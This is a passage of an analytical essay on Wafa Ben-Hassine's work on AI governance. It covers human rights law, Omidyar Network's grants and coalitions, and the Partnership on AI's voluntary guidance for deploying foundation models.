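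Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of moving work or sales to wherever the rules are weakest. Enforcement varies a great deal between countries, so a universal standard may not end the practice, though it would reflect the fact that a person's rights do not depend on where a company keeps its servers. Governments can reduce the problem by regulating whatever companies sell in their territory, or by making companies based there answer for their conduct abroad, as France's due diligence law does. Small countries have less leverage, since a company can simply leave.

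All three problems are worse because human rights treaties bind states, while most AI developers are companies. The UN Guiding Principles only partly fill this gap because they are not law. States' duty to protect people from private abuse is a better answer. The Human Rights Committee affirmed that duty in its General Comment 31 of 2004, so a government that lets companies violate privacy can itself be in breach of the Covenant. Ben-Hassine more or less took this approach in 2021, when she asked governments to make the rules and warned against treating the problem as one "that tech needs to solve". The approach is legally sound, but it leaves people in Egypt relying for protection on the government she had accused of spying on them and censoring them.

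### Exported values and the Global South

Ben-Hassine told the 2021 summit that "mostly white males who are based in California" had developed much of the world's technology. When companies deploy it elsewhere, she said, it carries values that "do not incorporate the rest of the world". Content moderation is a plausible example, because filters built mainly for English will make more mistakes in Tunisian Arabic.

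Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, similarly complain that the rules for AI build in the assumptions of richer countries. The Carnegie Endowment, which published their paper, cites a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, of which 58% came from Europe and North America. In 2022, North America earned almost 40% of global AI revenue with less than 8% of the world's population.

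These figures show who writes the rules and who earns the money, but they are only indirect evidence about values. A start-up in Nairobi could copy a Californian product along with the priorities built into it. The Chinese company Huawei has also sold surveillance systems to African governments, so California is not the only exporter.

If she is right, the more diverse teams and boards she called for in her 2022 article will not be enough, because a diverse team in San Francisco still answers to managers and investors there. Her 2021 proposal went further, with civil society groups from low-income countries taking part in governance and users having some ownership and control. She did not say how that would work, and it could mean anything from a seat on an advisory board to a veto over a product launch or a share in the company.

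Some advocates in the Global South focus more on who owns the technology. Global Voices' *The AI divide* (2025) asks who benefits from AI, and notes that technological progress in the North has often come with exploitation in the South. CIPESA, an African internet policy group, published a call for a "CERN for AI", a global public computing facility with a network of research centres that people in developing countries could use. The reasoning is that a few corporations control the computing power, and that even open-source models often depend on their infrastructure. On this view, a vote in a governance forum does little for a country that has to rent computing power from the companies it is trying to govern. Ben-Hassine made a similar call in 2022 for "de-concentrating who finances, creates, governs, and delivers digital tech", but did not include a plan for doing it.

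A sceptic could apply her complaint to human rights law too. In 1947 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association warned the UN against a declaration of rights that reflected only Western European and American values. When the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration the next year, colonial powers still ruled most of Africa.

The objection is weaker against the Covenant, on which her work mainly relies. The General Assembly adopted it by 106 votes to none, when dozens of newly independent African and Asian states were already members. Governments could also choose whether to join, whereas nobody asked Tunisians whether they wanted Facebook's rules. A government's consent does not establish that its people agree, particularly under a dictatorship. But the Sudanese, Lebanese and Iraqi activists in Ben-Hassine's 2016 paper used these rights against their own governments,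 which suggests that the rights are not merely a foreign imposition.

Universal rights still address only part of her complaint. The Covenant prohibits governments from spying on people or silencing them, but it barely addresses which languages a model should handle well or who should own the computers. The companion treaty on economic, social and cultural rights comes closer, because it includes a right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. The United States, where the Californian companies are based, signed that treaty in 1977 but has never ratified it, so it is not bound by it.

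### How far AI governance rests on human rights law

Existing treaties cover AI because they cover whatever a state does with it. In its *Oral Statement UN Global Digital Compact Thematic Deep Dives* (2023), made after Ben-Hassine had left, Access Now asked the UN to ground any new digital agreement in those treaties. The Global Digital Compact of 2024 affirmed human rights law but is not binding. The United Nations reported that Türk's July 2025 remarks on human rights duties also covered algorithmic bias.

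The General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance the following month and scheduled its first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Its agenda includes human rights, safety and helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Governments, companies and civil society can all take part, which partly provides the participation Ben-Hassine wanted. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make binding rules.

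In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature. One of its speakers at the Internet Governance Forum (2025) called it the first international treaty on AI and its impact on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join. The convention requires its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights throughout their life cycle, provide remedies and set up effective oversight. These requirements cover the main parts of the argument for law over ethics codes.

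The convention also has familiar weaknesses. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each state may either apply the same obligations to the rest of the private sector or address the risks by "other appropriate measures", which gives states wide discretion. States also need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect national security, although their other human rights obligations still apply. Governments used security laws to jail many of the people in *The Crime of Speech*. In a similar case involving AI surveillance, the defendant might have to rely on the Covenant instead, if the country had joined it.

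## Her work at Omidyar Network and the Partnership on AI

While governments negotiated these agreements, Ben-Hassine was working for Omidyar Network, a philanthropy founded in 2004 by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. It makes both grants and for-profit investments, and can pay researchers and campaigners to put pressure on governments and companies. By March 2026 it had committed more than $1.9 billion, according to Omidyar Network (2026).

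### From encrypted messaging to AI

Her first task was to address a problem that encryption creates. On an end-to-end encrypted app such as WhatsApp, only the sender and the recipients can read a message. This protects activists from the police, but it also means the company can't find and delete false rumours the way Facebook can on its public pages. Some governments wanted companies to build in a way for the police to read messages. In the 2020 Omidyar Network post that is almost certainly hers, the author called the debate over whether to encrypt a "non-starter" and asked what else could prevent harms such as lynchings in India.

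Ben-Hassine proposed changing how the apps work. In January 2022 Omidyar Network published *Beyond Encryption*, a strategy that faults app features for helping messages spread widely and fast. In the network's announcement, *Keeping misinformation, hate, and violence from going viral* (2022), she said the best solutions lie in "confronting the suboptimal design choices of platforms themselves". She added that censoring content raises concerns about privacy and free speech.

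WhatsApp had already tried one such change in April 2020, when it limited messages that people had forwarded many times to one new chat at a time. WhatsApp reported that the number of these messages fell by 70%. The app can count forwards without showing the company the text. A limit like this avoids the problem she had raised in 2019 with AI tools that delete lawful speech, because nobody has to decide which messages are false. But it also slows down true messages, including calls to join a protest.

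The network committed $10 million to the messaging work and had awarded nearly $3 million of it by the time of the announcement. Meedan, a non-profit that builds software for journalists, received $500,000 to expand its Crypto Chat project and its work against health misinformation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research group, received $537,360 to study how extremists use closed and encrypted platforms. Ben-Hassine led the messaging work, so she probably had a large say in both grants, but the announcement does not identify who approved them.

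Omidyar Network's unsigned November 2023 article lists the results of its team's work. The team backed a campaign by the advocacy group Public Citizen against WhatsApp's plan to limit the accounts of people who rejected a new privacy policy, and 28 groups signed a letter to the company. WhatsApp dropped the plan in May 2021 after talks with regulators and privacy experts, so the campaign may have helped. Most of the other results are about attention. For example, a grantee at the University of Texas advised the producers of a John Oliver episode that more than 8 million people watched, and later testified before Congress. These are real achievements, but they do not show that messaging apps became safer.

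By October 2025 her job had grown well beyond messaging. She led the network's work on online safety and oversaw its international engagement on AI, according to *Omidyar Network's Wafa Ben-Hassine Joins FAC Board of Directors* (2025), a press release from the First Amendment Coalition, a Californian free speech group. In both areas, a few companies hold the information that outsiders need to judge whether a product is safe. She isn't named in any of the network's AI grants described below, so her influence on them is hard to trace.

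### The network's AI strategy

Omidyar Network set out its position in its September 2023 paper, *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future*. It wanted people from many backgrounds to help decide what generative AI is for. It hoped the technology would add to what workers can do without replacing them wholesale. It also wanted rules in place before harm occurred, including liability for companies and "remedy and redress". That last demand is close to the human rights framework, although the paper does not mention human rights law.

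The paper also warned that society had two to three years before the models became too sophisticated and too embedded to audit or inspect. The three years ended in September 2026, but outside researchers still audit models, so the warning was overstated.

*Our Vision for a Responsible Tech Future* is the network's broader statement on technology. One copy dates from March 2025, but the 2023 paper links to a version that the network seems to have posted in September 2022, before Ben-Hassine's article for Context appeared that December. Her phrase about who "finances, creates, governs, and delivers" technology and her comparison with nuclear energy and biomedicine both appear in the vision almost word for word. She signed the article, so she presumably agreed with it, but it is weak evidence that the ideas were her own. The overlap may also explain why the article is so much vaguer than her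 legal writing.

The vision's "primary focus is the United States", and the Omidyar Network page on governance describes work in the US and Europe. This is a little awkward for someone who had complained that Californian technology leaves out the rest of the world. The network argues that Silicon Valley dominates digital technology, so what happens in the US affects everyone. That is a good reason to pursue American rules for American companies, but it doesn't give Tunisians or Kenyans a say in those rules, which was her complaint.

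Omidyar Network has assembled a generative AI portfolio of about $30 million, according to *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Action News Jax. At least one of its partners has sought binding law. The Model Alliance campaigned for a New York law requiring fashion workers' consent before anyone makes a digital replica of them.

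Omidyar Network has also joined two larger coalitions. *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) announced that ten foundations would contribute more than $200 million in areas chosen by Kamala Harris, then US vice president. In October 2025, the network and the MacArthur Foundation launched Humanity AI, the coalition Ben-Hassine helped create.

| Commitment | Sum | Funders | Priorities |
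|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI portfolio | About $30 million by March 2026 | Omidyar Network | Broader participation, workers, public oversight |
| 2023 initiative | More than $200 million | Ten foundations | Democracy and rights, public-interest innovation, workers, accountability, international rules |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Ten foundations | Democracy, education, the humanities, labour, security |

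Adding these sums together could count some money twice, because six foundations belong to both coalitions and members can count grants they make through their own programmes. International rules, the subject closest to Ben-Hassine's portfolio, were a priority in 2023 but are not among the five priorities in *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Some of her concerns remain, since the democracy priority covers free expression and accountability for AI.

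Humanity AI also has a shared fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. Almeida (2026) reports in *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call* that the fund's first round, in May 2026, came to $18 million, including $8 million for twelve organisations.

### Kubzansky on existential risk and present harms

In April 2024 Mike Kubzansky, then the network's chief executive, wrote an essay for Context about which dangers of AI to address first. He described three camps. People worried about existential risk want governments to focus on preventing AI catastrophes such as human extinction. Effective accelerationists expect AI to bring an age of plenty. A third group, mostly researchers and civil society organisations, prioritises harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and scams.

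Kubzansky argued that governments did not have to choose. He wrote that they could not guard against the long-term risks without first confronting AI in the present. He also noted that two of the camps already agreed on the need for guardrails and were wasting effort fighting each other.

He is right about institutions. A regulator with the power to inspect models can look for both bias and dangerous capabilities, and a country without one can do neither. His argument is weaker on budgets, because checking whether a model treats loan applicants fairly takes different experts from checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and a small agency may have to pick one. He also wrote that AI would have to improve substantially before the gravest risks arose. It has since done so, which makes it harder to put off addressing those risks.

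The essay is Kubzansky's alone. Ben-Hassine did not sign it, and none of her statements discussed here takes a position on existential risk.

### How the Partnership on AI's guidance works

Her closest involvement with the safety of advanced models came through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other technology companies founded in 2016. In December 2022 the partnership formed its Safety-Critical AI Steering Committee, whose members came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Omidyar Network and several research institutes, according to *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023). Ben-Hassine held the Omidyar Network seat.

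The committee oversaw *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which the Partnership released on 24 October 2023, a week before the UK's AI safety summit. The guidance is for companies that build foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data and used by others to build many applications.

A company using the guidance's website first chooses its type of model. A specialised model does one narrow task, such as generating music. The advanced category covers chatbots, image generators and scientific models. A frontier model goes well beyond the current state of the art, uses far more computing power than usual, or can take actions in the real world. If a model fits two categories, the company should choose the more capable category.

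The company then chooses how to release the model. In an open release, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In a restricted release, customers use the model through the company's servers. The company can also keep the model in-house or release it for research only.

The website then produces a list of up to 22 guidelines. Five cover research and development, six cover the period before release, four cover the period after it, and seven cover the model's effects on society. Most come with a suggested minimum of baseline practices, and recommended practices that go further. All 22 apply to a frontier model with a restricted release. A company should repeat the process if it greatly expands what the model can do.

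Suppose a firm is building a model that can read text and images and operate a computer by itself, and plans to sell access through its servers. The model counts as frontier because it can act in the world, so the full list applies. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), a later checklist for frontier models offered through a firm's own servers, gives the details.

Before development, the firm forecasts what the model will be able to do and writes a "pre-systems card" describing the tests it plans. It starts with a small version, looks for problems and fixes them before building a larger one. Before release, it gives outside researchers access and hires people to attack the model to find its weaknesses. It publishes the main facts about the training data and computing power, unless doing so would be dangerous. It also assesses the model's impact on human rights, in line with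 the UN Guiding Principles.

That assessment should list governments that punish speech among the risks. The firm therefore bans using the model to help them do so in its terms, and checks who its customers are. A contractor still gets through and uses the model to search Facebook for posts that "disturb public order" in the country where Salma, the nurse from the cholera example, lives. The software flags her post about the water, and the police arrest her.

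The firm may detect the contractor's activity through monitoring and can then cut off access. The baseline practices also include a secure channel for people outside the firm to report safety incidents, so Salma's lawyer could tell the firm about the arrest. But reporting it would not in itself give her a remedy, and none of the 22 guidelines includes compensation for her. Consulting people the model affects indirectly is only a recommended practice.

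The human rights part falls short of the UN Guiding Principles in other ways. Under the principles, companies should report publicly on serious risks, but the guidance makes this only a recommended practice. The lists for specialised models leave out human rights due diligence, although the principles apply to every company and allow less effort for smaller risks.

### Her endorsement

The Partnership published supporting statements with the guidance, including one from Ben-Hassine. She wrote of a great need for a process that "centers the voices of civil society organizations in decision-making and governance". She called the guidance a "refreshing shift in paradigm" and praised the process as collaborative and diverse. She did not comment on any particular guideline.

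The process was broad, with more than 40 institutions taking part, but the praise for its diversity is too generous. Of the 15 listed members of the working group, eight worked for technology companies and two for the Partnership itself. The other five came from research and policy organisations in the US and Europe, and none came from an organisation based in the Global South. In 2021 she had wanted groups from poorer countries to help govern technology, and by that standard the working group was not very diverse.

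The guidance is also voluntary, which seems to conflict with a career spent on legal duties and remedies. Partnership on AI (2023) announced it as guidelines for "voluntary action". A company breaks no law by ignoring it, and Salma could not take the company to court for doing so.

The Partnership replies that it meant the guidance to complement regulation, not replace it. This is a fair reply, because in October 2023 no major jurisdiction had a comprehensive law in force for foundation models, and companies were releasing them anyway. A lawyer who wants binding rules can reasonably help write voluntary ones in the meantime, particularly if legislators might copy them. However, companies could cite the voluntary rules as a reason not to pass a law.

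Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who sat on the same committee, addressed this problem in her own statement, which supported the guidance but began by saying that "we urgently need updated regulation" of harms from automated systems. Ben-Hassine's statement has no such caveat. She probably still favored regulation, since she had called for government rules in 2021 and stronger regulators in 2022, but her endorsement would have been better with a sentence like Bhandari's.

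### What became of the guidance

The Partnership took public comments until January 2024. Many were about open models, which other companies can modify after release. In July it published advice that spread responsibility to the companies that adapt these models, host them or build applications on them. In November it added checklists for three common combinations of model and release.

The Partnership also offered its experience to the European Union. In *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024), it urged the officials preparing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to match the rules to the type of model and release. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties behind it are binding under the EU's AI Act. Voluntary guidance is supposed to lead to law in this way, though the Partnership's offer does not show that the EU took its advice.

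After that the project seems to have stalled. In August 2026 the newest item on its page, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, was the November 2024 post about the EU. By then the Partnership had announced that it would focus on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. It had promised to use a public reporting process to provide yearly examples or analysis of how the guidance worked in practice, but the page lists none. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether any company changed a release because of the guidance.

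### Foundation money and civil society

Ben-Hassine wanted civil society to have more say over AI, and at Omidyar Network she helped decide which civil society groups to fund. Critics of philanthropy object that foundations shape the groups they fund. A group that depends on grants may choose projects its funder likes and avoid criticising that funder. Grantees also cannot remove a foundation's board the way voters can remove a government. Omidyar Network is funded by a billionaire's fortune, although it wrote in its 2023 paper that decisions about technology should not rest with a few, including "the wealthy".

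The messaging programme is a good test of the objection. The network regarded the debate over whether to encrypt as closed. It then funded workshops on harm in encrypted apps, run by the Stanford Internet Observatory, which left out any discussion of giving the police special access. The network may have influenced that choice, but the Observatory's explanation is that decades of argument about such access had achieved little. The network may have chosen researchers who already agreed with it. Even then, its money affected the debate, because researchers who disagreed had to look elsewhere for funding.

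While at the network, Ben-Hassine also joined the board of the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who work on online safety. *Get To Know Our New Interim ED and New Board Members* introduces her by her Omidyar Network title, and LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists the network among the institute's donors. Funders often sit on the boards of groups they support, and there is no sign that she misused the position, but the arrangement gives one funder influence through both money and a board seat. The network also helps pay for the Associated Press's coverage of AI. The agency disclosed this in its story about the network and said that it alone controls the content.

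Refusing the money would not make these groups independent, because their main alternatives are often governments and technology companies, which have more to gain from weak oversight. Having several funders and publishing the terms of their grants would help more. A pooled fund such as Humanity AI's frees a group from relying on one foundation, but if ten large foundations coordinate their choices, a group that they all reject may struggle to find another funder.

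Industry also has far more money. The Star's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with US$500mil* (2025) describes Humanity AI as an attempt to reduce the influence of wealthy developers. The coalition's $500 million is spread over five years, or $100 million a year, and shared among labour, education, the arts and other causes. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, 80 times the coalition's total. Kubzansky told the Associated Press that technology companies will always outspend philanthropy.

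That comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the companies' money goes on computers and staff, so political spending is a better one. Leading the Future, an American political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Humanity AI's ten foundations have pledged to spend about that much in a year, but US law bars private foundations from supporting candidates. They can still pay for research, lawsuits and public campaigns, which cost much less than elections. In Tunisia in 2018, Ben-Hassine and a few colleagues won changes to a bill with amendments and access to the right committee members.
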